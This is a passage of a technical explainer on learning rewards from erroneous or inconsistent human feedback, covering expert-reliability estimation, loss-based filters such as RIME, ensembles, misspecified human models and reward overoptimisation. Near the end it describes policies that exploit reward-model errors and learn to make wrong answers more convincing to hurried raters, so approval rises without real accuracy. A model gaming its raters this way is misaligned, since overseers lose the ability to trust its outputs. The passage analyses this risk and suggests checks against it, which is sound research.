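Someone who is right 10% of the time on two-choice questions is a reversed expert. REALM cannot represent this because β cannot be negative, so the best it can do is ignore her labels. The formula fits the labels better if the language model gives the two reversed experts' answers, since it then matches two people instead of one. Yet the largest model scored 76% on this test, close to its 78% with correct labels. When it treated all the labels equally, it learned to give wrong answers and scored 26%.

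The language model's existing knowledge probably determined the direction. In a smaller model, accuracy was 66% when β could change quickly but 42% when it changed more slowly, because the model learned the wrong labels before it learned which experts to ignore. An agent with no prior knowledge of the task would not have this protection.

### Reliability when nobody knows the right answer

When people judge chatbot responses, there may be no correct answer to check their judgments against. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from the disagreements alone. Like Dawid-Skene, their method alternates between estimating the most likely verdict on each pair of responses (A, B or a tie) and estimating how often each person gives each verdict when another is correct. A person's reliability is their average accuracy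 over the three verdicts.

In a dataset with 227 annotators, the average reliability was 0.65. Most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. An agent should not treat these people as poor experts, and a prior that keeps scores near the average until there is more evidence would help prevent this.

Using the reliability estimates also raised the share of tied pairs from 12% under a plain vote to 29%. Huang and colleagues drop these pairs and give more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable people agree. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the pair counts a little more than half as much as a unanimous one.

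This raised one language model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but slightly lowered another's, from 78.2% to 77.1%. A second dataset had no annotator identities, so the method used each judgement's position in the list instead. The reliability scores for that dataset are hard to interpret because one position may cover several people.

Huang and colleagues say that the estimated verdict is a way to combine diverse opinions and need not be objectively correct. A low score therefore means that a person often disagrees with the consensus, perhaps because they are careless, have unusual taste or notice things that others miss.

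### Filtering answers by their loss

An agent with only one expert, or with no record of who answered what, can still look for single answers that seem wrong. The usual sign is the training loss,

loss = −log P(the answer the expert gave),

where P comes from the current reward model. An answer with a predicted probability of 88% has a loss of 0.13, and one with a probability of 12% has a loss of 2.1. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a randomly flipped answer usually has a high loss early in training.

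Much of this work builds on the simulated experts in *B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark. One makes Bradley-Terry errors, and another answers 10% of questions wrong at random. A third gives more weight to the end of each clip, so that a step ten before the last counts about a third as much as the last. Two others never err, but one skips a pair when both clips are poor, and the other calls a tie when the clips are about equally good. On a difficult four-legged walking task, these two were more useful than an expert who always picked the better clip.

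*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) handles wrong answers with two loss thresholds. It keeps answers with a loss below the lower threshold, flips those above the upper one and ignores the rest. The upper threshold is 6.9, which corresponds to a predicted probability of one in a thousand.

The lower threshold depends on how well the reward model fits the answers it already trusts. Suppose the largest loss among them is ρ. The model then gives each of these answers a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so the opposite answer would have a loss of at least

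−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, this is about 2.35. Cheng and colleagues add a margin that shrinks during training, because the agent keeps reaching new situations where even correct answers can be surprising.

With an accurate reward model, this filter would keep a wrong answer to the highway question, because the loss for that answer is only 2.1. It would flip the expert's mistaken choice of one good plus four bads over five fairs in the running example, because that answer has a loss of 12.5. The filter therefore deals with the errors on easy questions that the Bradley-Terry model handles badly.

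The next table shows the results when a simulated expert gave wrong answers to 30% of questions at random. The simple filter drops the answers with the highest loss, up to 30% of them.

| Task | No filter | Simple filter | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (score) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking (score) | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammering (success) | 9% | 38% | 59% |

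On two of the tasks, the simple filter did almost as well as RIME, though its limit happened to match the true error rate. RIME also needed many answers. On the button task it succeeded 80% of the time with 20,000 answers but 39% with 10,000.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips, and almost 40% of their answers conflicted with a reward that experts had designed. With 100 of these answers, RIME trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE. The designed reward was the only standard for judging the answers, so some of the students' "errors" may have been reasonable views about what makes a good backflip.

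### Errors that the filter keeps

Random flips are the easiest errors for such a filter to find. Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that depend on what the expert sees. In the harder version below, the errors fall on pairs that look alike and have nearly equal learned rewards. Each score is the average of five runs.

| Task | Type of error | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
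| Walking | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | Alike and nearly tied | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |
| Running | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Alike and nearly tied | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Four-legged walking | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Alike and nearly tied | 326 | 231 | 156 | 91 |

At a 10% error rate, scores were lower with structured errors than with random errors in 20 of 24 cases, across all eight types of structured error tested. But results varied widely between runs, and on the walking task the type of error made little difference.

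Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods without a filter. RIME came first in 6% of cases on the running task, 37% on walking and 44% on four-legged walking. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in about 25% of cases, so the filter seems to help on some tasks and hurt on others.

The filter doesn't remove wrong answers when two options are nearly tied, because the reward model doesn't confidently predict either one. If the model gives each option a probability of 50%, either answer has a loss of 0.7, so the filter keeps it.

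Systematic errors get past filters for another reason. Suppose the agent has 20 answers to similar questions about light contact. Eighteen come from people who cannot see it and are wrong, and two are correct. A reward model that matches these frequencies gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%, so the wrong answers have a loss of 0.1 and the correct ones 2.3. A filter that keeps the 12 answers with the lowest loss keeps only wrong ones. Training on these makes the model more confident, and the loss of the two correct answers may rise above 6.9, at which point RIME would flip them.

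All these numbers would be the same if 18 answers had been correct and two had been random slips. The filter works like a majority vote among answers to similar questions, so it fails when most of those answers are wrong.

Discarding apparent mistakes can also remove correct answers about rare situations. Suppose moving onto the shoulder is usually bad, but correct when an ambulance approaches from behind. If ambulances appear in only a few comparisons, the reward model will at first predict the usual answer, and the correct ones will look like mistakes. Before deleting such answers, a designer could group them by what their clips have in common. Random slips should be scattered, whereas a cluster of surprising answers about ambulances probably means that the model has failed to account for them.

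Some structured errors are relatively easy to detect. With 30% of answers wrong, RIME scored 625 on the walking task when the errors fell on clips that differed greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, compared with 363 when the errors were random. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter learned to recognise these clips.

### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

A filter that relies on one reward model can reinforce that model's mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models arranged in a circle. Each model selects the 60% of answers in a batch on which its loss is lowest, and the next model trains on those answers. The models start with different random weights and receive the answers in different orders, so their mistakes should differ.

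The agent also receives one to three expert demonstrations. It imitates them before it asks any questions and continues to do so while it learns from comparisons. This gives it some information that the wrong answers cannot distort.

When 40% of the answers were flipped at random, agents succeeded about 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. Their success rates were higher than those of other methods given the same demonstrations, by nearly 40 percentage points for pressing a button, 60 for opening a drawer and 70 for hammering. But when only 20% of answers are wrong, keeping 60% of all answers discards at least a quarter of the correct ones.

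The circle of models protects against a mistake that one model makes by chance. It protects less against systematic error, because all three models learn from the same answers. In the example with light contact, each would pass on the same wrong answers. The demonstrations could help there if the person who gave them can see the contact.

Huang and colleagues also used a vision-language model as the expert for the drawer task, where up to 40% of its answers were wrong. Their method improved the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. This result covers only one task. It is still better evidence than the tests with random flips, because Li and colleagues found that vision-language models err mostly on similar images.

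### Disagreement that is not error

Apart from the backflip test, all these filter results come from simulated experts or vision-language models. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used comparisons from real people, including 100 crowd workers for the walking, running and maze tasks. They argue that people often disagree because they judge by different criteria, such as smoothness or speed, and that a single reward model averages these criteria into a reward that suits nobody.

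The method trains four reward models that share most of their network. For each trajectory, another part of the network sets how much each model contributes to the final reward. On six walking, running and hopping tasks, the average score was 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single reward model. The difference was negligible when the answers came from only 10 people and grew as the number of people increased.

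Yuan and colleagues also adapted RIME's filter to this fixed dataset. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, it raised the average score of a simple reward model from 60.7 to 67.3. On five robot-arm tasks, average success was about the same with the filter (62.5%) as without it (62.7%), and it fell on three of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter was removing answers to ambiguous questions. When they flipped extra answers at random, the filtered model's performance fell less than that of the others, as expected from a filter built for random flips.

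PrefMoE does not learn what each person wants. Its mixture of reward models depends only on the trajectory, not on who is answering, so two people who disagree about the same clip still get the same reward. The experiments also score PrefMoE by the benchmarks' own rewards or success tests, so they measure how well it recovers one standard goal from varied answers.

The distinction matters most when the agent can flip answers. Suppose three passengers would accept a light touch of bumpers to save time, and a fourth would not. A method that assumes one shared reward will treat the fourth passenger as unreliable. If he disagrees often enough, the agent will reverse his answers and count them as support for what he objects to. Hosseini and colleagues warn that flipping is appropriate only when everyone shares an underlying objective.

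A designer can check why an expert disagrees before letting the agent lower its estimate of that expert's reliability. An expert whose answers are reversed will also get obvious questions wrong, such as whether a serious crash is better than an empty road, while someone with unusual priorities will get them right. The agent can check whether an expert missed something by describing the disputed detail in words and asking again. If the expert changes the answer, the first one was probably a mistake. If the expert understands the situation and gives the same answer, it is probably a real preference, and the designer has to decide whose preferences the agent should follow.

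## What expert errors do to the learned reward

Weighting experts and filtering answers remove some mistakes, but rarely all. The remaining mistakes distort the learned reward that the agent uses to plan. Even random mistakes that favour neither option can lead to a worse plan.

### Random slips shrink large differences most

Suppose the expert's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a share ε of her answers flip by accident. Let Δ be the difference in reward between two options times her precision. As in the flip-rate models of earlier sections, the chance that she reports the first option is

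P = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε (1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ).

An agent that doesn't know about the slips fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With enough answers, it learns the difference that reproduces the frequencies it sees:

learned Δ = log(P / (1 − P)).

If ε is below one half, P is above one half exactly when Δ is positive. The agent therefore orders any two options correctly if it has compared them often enough. But it underestimates how far apart they are, as this table shows for ε = 0.2.

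| True difference | Picks the better option, no slips | Picks the better option, 20% slips | Learned difference | Share of true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 | 41% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 | 23% |

The expert picks the better option at most 80% of the time, no matter how clear the question is, so the agent never learns a reward difference above log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Small differences keep almost 60% of their size, and large ones keep much less. This uneven shrinkage can change which policy is best, whereas shrinking all differences by the same factor would not.

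This matters because the agent plans by adding up rewards. Suppose it has compared each of two states with a baseline state worth 0. A visit to the first state is worth 3 and a visit to the second is worth 0.5, but the agent has learned values of 1.22 and 0.296. With five steps, it can visit the first state once and stay in the baseline state for the other four, or it can visit the second state five times. The first plan is better, with a true total of 3 against 2.5. But the learned totals are 1.22 and 1.48, so the agent picks the second plan.

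Asking the expert to compare the two plans directly would help, because she would pick the better one 57% of the time even with her slips. The agent would gain nothing from more answers to the same questions, since it has already matched the frequencies of her answers exactly.

### Correcting for slips takes more answers

An agent that knows ε can undo the distortion by solving the first formula for σ(Δ):

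σ(Δ) = (P − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With P = 0.772 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.953, which corresponds to the true difference of 3. The drawback is that the agent needs many more answers. Liu and colleagues measure how much a comparison reveals by its Fisher information, which for an expert who never slips is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) per answer. With slips it becomes

((1 − 2ε) σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)))² / (P(1 − P)).

The standard error of the estimated difference is roughly one over the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.25 for a difference of 0.5, the agent needs about 70 answers without slips and 200 with them. For a difference of 3, it needs about 350 without slips and 3,800 with them. Large differences need more answers because the expert's choice frequencies hardly change as the difference grows. With slips, the expert picks the better option 77.2% of the time at a difference of 3 and 78.2%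 at 3.5.

The correction also depends on a good estimate of ε. If the agent assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, it values the first plan at 1.65 and the second at 1.86, and still chooses the wrong plan. If it assumes 25%, its model allows no frequency above 75%, so it cannot match the observed 77%, and its estimate for the first state grows without limit.

The same correction exists for language models. Hosseini and colleagues mention Robust DPO, a 2024 method that adjusts for random flips while training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

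### Systematic errors become more certain

Knowing the flip rate does not help with the expert who cannot see light contact between bumpers. In the highway example, she mistakes the step where the bumpers touch for a step in a clear lane, so the early merge looks 0.6 better to her than the shoulder. With a precision of 5, she picks the merge 95% of the time.

The agent concludes that the shoulder is worse by 0.6, when it is actually better by 0.4, so the car bumps into another car every time it faces this choice. The 95% interval for the difference narrows from about −0.78 to −0.42 after 100 answers to −0.66 to −0.54 after 1,000. More answers therefore make the agent more certain of the wrong value, much as the hidden wrong answer did in the bad, fair and good example.

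To correct such an error, the agent needs a better human model, which is an account of how this expert's answers depend on what she wants. The Bradley-Terry formula and the noisy rule that Lopes and colleagues use for demonstrations are both human models. No human model is exactly right, so designers need to know how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

### How far a small modelling error can move the reward

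Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in the human model affect the reward learned from demonstrations. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model predicts the probability of every action correctly. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

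Their first result is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the agent infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, sets which end of the range the person prefers. The agent sees a single action, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overvalues actions in a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so this error barely affects the person's overall behaviour, but the only demonstration happens to fall inside it.

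Hong and colleagues point out that such a person is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data are. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove a much more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × divergence.

Here k measures how sharply the log-probability of the observed actions curves downwards as the reward parameters change. If k is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves this distance limit, so a more accurate human model guarantees a smaller maximum error in the learned reward.

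Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Even simple tasks can violate it. Suppose going up leads to a choice between two prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and going sideways leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For a person who discounts later rewards more heavily than the agent assumes, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

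2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is about 167. That is too large to be a useful guarantee, even though the discount factors are almost the same.

The experiments give more practical grounds for optimism. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side. The agent had to infer the pad's position, and its estimate improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play towards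 how people really played.

These tests were fairly easy. Each had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. In the test based on real players, the demonstrations came from a program that imitated all ten players, and the agent's best model of the expert was that same program. A designer would rarely have such an accurate model of an expert.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring the error in the reward by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing how the reward ranks policies. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but rank policies in opposite orders.

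### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent with a wrong model of the human still learns a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, or even the same ranking of all policies. Neither criterion uses distances. The paper assumes unlimited demonstrations, so the agent knows the expert's policy exactly.

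The answer depends on the model:

- If the agent assumes that the expert always acts optimally, no deviation from that assumption is guaranteed to be harmless.
- If the agent assumes the noisy choice rule, a wrong precision is harmless, as explained earlier. If it only needs the best policy, it can tolerate any pattern of errors in which the expert's most frequent actions are the best ones.
- If the agent assumes that the expert balances reward against keeping her actions random (the maximum causal entropy model), it can get the weight on randomness wrong and still rank all policies correctly.
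- Under any of these models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions change the state can lead to a reward with different best policies.

The second result is consistent with the example of the two plans, where random slips led to a wrong choice although the expert usually picked the better state. Skalse and Abate's expert demonstrates the whole task, so her most frequent actions already take the later steps into account. The expert in the example compares single states, and the agent has to combine the results into plans she has never judged. The same problem arises when an agent takes a reward from demonstrations to a new task. Skalse and Abate show that none of these models can guarantee the right policy once the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the model describes the expert perfectly.

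The discount factor matters so much because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose we assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. These additions cancel along any path, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best. But they cancel only if future rewards are discounted by the same γ.

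Suppose the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and the expert uses 0.90. The agent's data fit the altered reward as well as the original, but at the expert's discount factor the alteration leaves an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) for each move. If Φ is 100 in one state, every arrival there brings an extra point, as much as a step in a clear lane on the highway. A larger Φ can make the extra reward arbitrarily large.

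*Quantifying the Sensitivity* showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had earlier expected. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. However close the assumed discount factor is to the expert's, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions change the state.

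The paper also shows that two very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. With a precision of 5, an expert who values "left" above "right" by 0.01 goes left 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% if she values "right" more by the same amount. A tiny error in the observed frequencies is therefore enough to reverse the learned reward. Choosing the wrong side lowers the value by only 0.01, but the distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts reversing a trivial preference as heavily as reversing a strong one.

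These results allow every possible reward, which is the main reason they are much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues assume that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best, which rules out additions like the one above. A designer can do something similar by limiting the form of the reward. For instance, if only one move in the task earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes the best policy. But if the limits aren't true of the expert, they become another wrong assumption.

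### When irrationality helps

An irrational expert can teach an agent more than a perfect one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrationality sometimes hinders reward inference and sometimes helps it, provided the agent knows what kind of irrationality the expert has. One possible reason, given earlier for logistic errors, is that the frequency of errors shows how strongly the expert prefers one option to another, while error-free answers show only the order of her preferences.

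The agent can lose far more by getting the expert's irrationality wrong. In one example, a person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward at the bottom and ignores another at the top. The person looks at most four steps ahead and cannot see the top reward, so the walk is no evidence of how large it is. An agent that assumes the noisy choice rule treats the person as nearly rational and wrongly concludes that the top reward isn't much better, since a nearly rational person would otherwise have walked to it.

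Chan and colleagues tested this on randomly generated tasks and a driving task. On both, wrongly assuming that the expert followed the noisy choice rule did far more harm than switching from one kind of irrationality to another. A designer may therefore gain more from finding out how an expert is biased than from looking for a less biased expert.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Ideally, the agent would work out the expert's biases from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why behaviour alone is not enough. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Several strange combinations fit any behaviour perfectly:

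- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite, and the planner always picks the worst action.

In the second case, a driver who bumps another car wanted to bump it. Watching her on other roads cannot show which of the three combinations is correct, because they all predict the same actions everywhere. Without further assumptions, the agent cannot rule out that its policy will lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

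Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work here. They say a strange combination needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a sensible one also has to specify every bias. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's biases would have to include that too.

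One objection is that a sensible account can be complicated and still be the simplest available. If people's behaviour comes from goals they pursue imperfectly, describing those goals and imperfections may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The strange combinations would then be slightly longer, because they add something to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument on this point is mostly qualitative, and state the conclusion as a conjecture.

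Even if the objection is right, it barely applies to the reversed combination. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner makes the description only slightly longer, so simplicity gives the agent very little reason to prefer the original. It is also unclear whether a human brain contains anything as simple as one reward and one planner.

Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists also split what they observe into laws of nature and starting conditions, and strange splits fit there too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. With preferences the choice matters a great deal, because two agents that attribute opposite goals to the driver predict the same driving but do opposite things when they take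 the wheel for her.

The agent therefore needs some assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Some are easy to state. For example, assuming that a crash is worse than an empty road rules out all three strange combinations. But it does not settle subtler cases, such as whether a driver who squeezes into small gaps is careless or in a hurry. Asking her may help, but her answer is also behaviour, and the agent needs an assumption about when to believe it.

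### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward can be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour, because the agent looks for whatever scores highest. Write

learned reward = true reward + error.

A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the learned reward greatly overestimates it. The more behaviours the agent compares, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one ranks first partly because of error.

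Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours, and their true rewards and the errors in their learned rewards both vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest learned reward scores about 2.5 on average, but half of that is error, so its true reward averages only 1.25. That is still better than a random choice, and in this case searching further would keep improving the true reward.

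Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one response in a thousand from a language model is worthless but gets the highest possible score. An agent that picks the best-scoring of 10 responses chooses a worthless one about 1% of the time. This rises to 10% with 100 responses and 63% with 1,000. Yet the flaw would affect only about one in 500 randomly chosen comparisons, so testing the reward on such comparisons would barely reveal it.

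Optimisation also leads the agent into situations where there is little data. Liu and colleagues point out that a trained policy may produce responses that were rare or absent when people gave their answers. The reward model must extrapolate to score these responses, and if it scores one too highly, training pushes the policy towards it.

In an interactive method, the agent can show these new behaviours to the expert. An expert who sees that they are bad will correct the reward, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she can't see what is wrong, she will confirm the error, and the agent will go further in the same direction.

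The usual protection for language models is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The agent then maximises

average learned reward − τ × KL divergence from the original model,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This limits how far the policy can go in search of errors, but it also limits real improvement, and it does not correct the reward.

Liu and colleagues describe another approach, which lowers the reward wherever it is uncertain. For example, the agent can train several reward models and subtract a measure of their disagreement from their average. Suppose three models score one response 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 6 and 3. The second has the higher average, 6, but subtracting its standard deviation of 2.4 leaves 3.6, so the agent chooses the first. This works against errors that only one model makes. If all three models have learned from the same misled expert, they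 will all give a response the same wrong score, and the subtraction won't change it.

### Wrong and misled ratings of language models

The flip formula helps explain a result from the previous section. When Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one good rater and two poor ones, about 63% of the labels were wrong, and treating the labels equally did far more harm on a two-choice test than on a four-choice one. With two choices, this error rate is above the limit of one half, so the right answer becomes the less common label.

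Wrong ratings do the most harm when they agree with each other. With four choices, each wrong answer received only about 21% of the labels, while the right one received 37%.

The repeated questions suggested that real raters make random slips about 20% of the time. Slips at that rate would not change the order of the compared responses. Misled raters are a different problem, because training itself can increase their errors. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Raters with little time approve every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, so they approve 72% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 84%, although the model is no more accurate. A test of the raters before training would have found a 30% error rate on wrong answers, half the rate after training.

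A model can learn to do anything that reliably sways the raters, but it cannot exploit their random slips because it cannot learn to cause them. Liu and colleagues report that models trained on learned rewards may become repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style, which earns high scores from the reward model but poor ones from people.

Ratings from a language model are cheaper than ratings from people, but the model can introduce its own biases, so many developers keep some human ratings as a check. In mathematics and programming, a program can often test whether an answer is right, so that part of the task needs no rater. Liu and colleagues note that these tests usually don't measure qualities such as tone, safety and helpfulness.

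### Checking a learned reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* recommends examining a learned reward carefully before relying on it. A designer can test the reward on new answers, compare it with the expert's choices in new situations and look at the behaviour it produces.

For the first check, the designer sets aside some questions and has a better-informed expert answer them, because the original expert's answers would contain the same mistakes as the training data. This second expert might watch the highway clips in slow motion, or have an hour instead of five minutes to check a language model's answer.

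The designer should compare probabilities as well as choices. In the example with 20% slips, the learned reward ranks the better state higher in every question, as the true reward does, so counting correct choices doesn't reveal the error. But the learned reward predicts that the expert will pick the first state over the baseline 77% of the time, while an expert who doesn't slip picks it 95% of the time. This gap shows that the agent has underestimated the difference in reward between the two.

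This check misses any mistake that the better-informed expert also makes, as well as rare errors. If one response in a thousand has the flaw described earlier, a test with 500 comparisons contains one flawed response on average. Even if the reward gets that comparison wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

The second check uses the learned reward to predict what the expert will do in situations not used in training. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that each new environment rules out the rewards that would have led the expert to act differently there. If the agent can freely choose how actions change the state, a few well-chosen environments are enough to identify the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant.

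In a good test situation, the expert has to make a choice that was not in the training questions. In the example of the two plans, the designer could let the expert take the five steps herself. The learned reward predicts that she will visit the second state five times, but an expert who plans well would visit the first.

Amin and Singh's result assumes that the expert acts optimally. A real expert may make mistakes in an unfamiliar situation, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. An agent with the wrong reward can also predict the expert correctly. For example, the driver who cannot see light contact will merge too early on every new road, as the agent predicts, and Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed combination passes every test of this kind.

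The third check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. This is the most direct way to find rewards that are too high, because training steers the policy towards them. It helps to save the policy at several stages of training and ask a well-informed expert to rate each version without seeing the learned reward. If the learned reward keeps rising while the expert's ratings fall, the policy has started to exploit errors in the reward. The designer can then go back to an earlier version and ask new questions about the behaviour that has appeared since.

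Inspection can miss rare failures. If a policy fails once in a thousand runs, someone who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and they would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A policy can also behave well in the test environment and fail when conditions change, because the reward is wrong about situations that haven't come up yet. If training has made wrong answers more convincing, inspectors with the same information and time limits as the original raters will probably approve them too.
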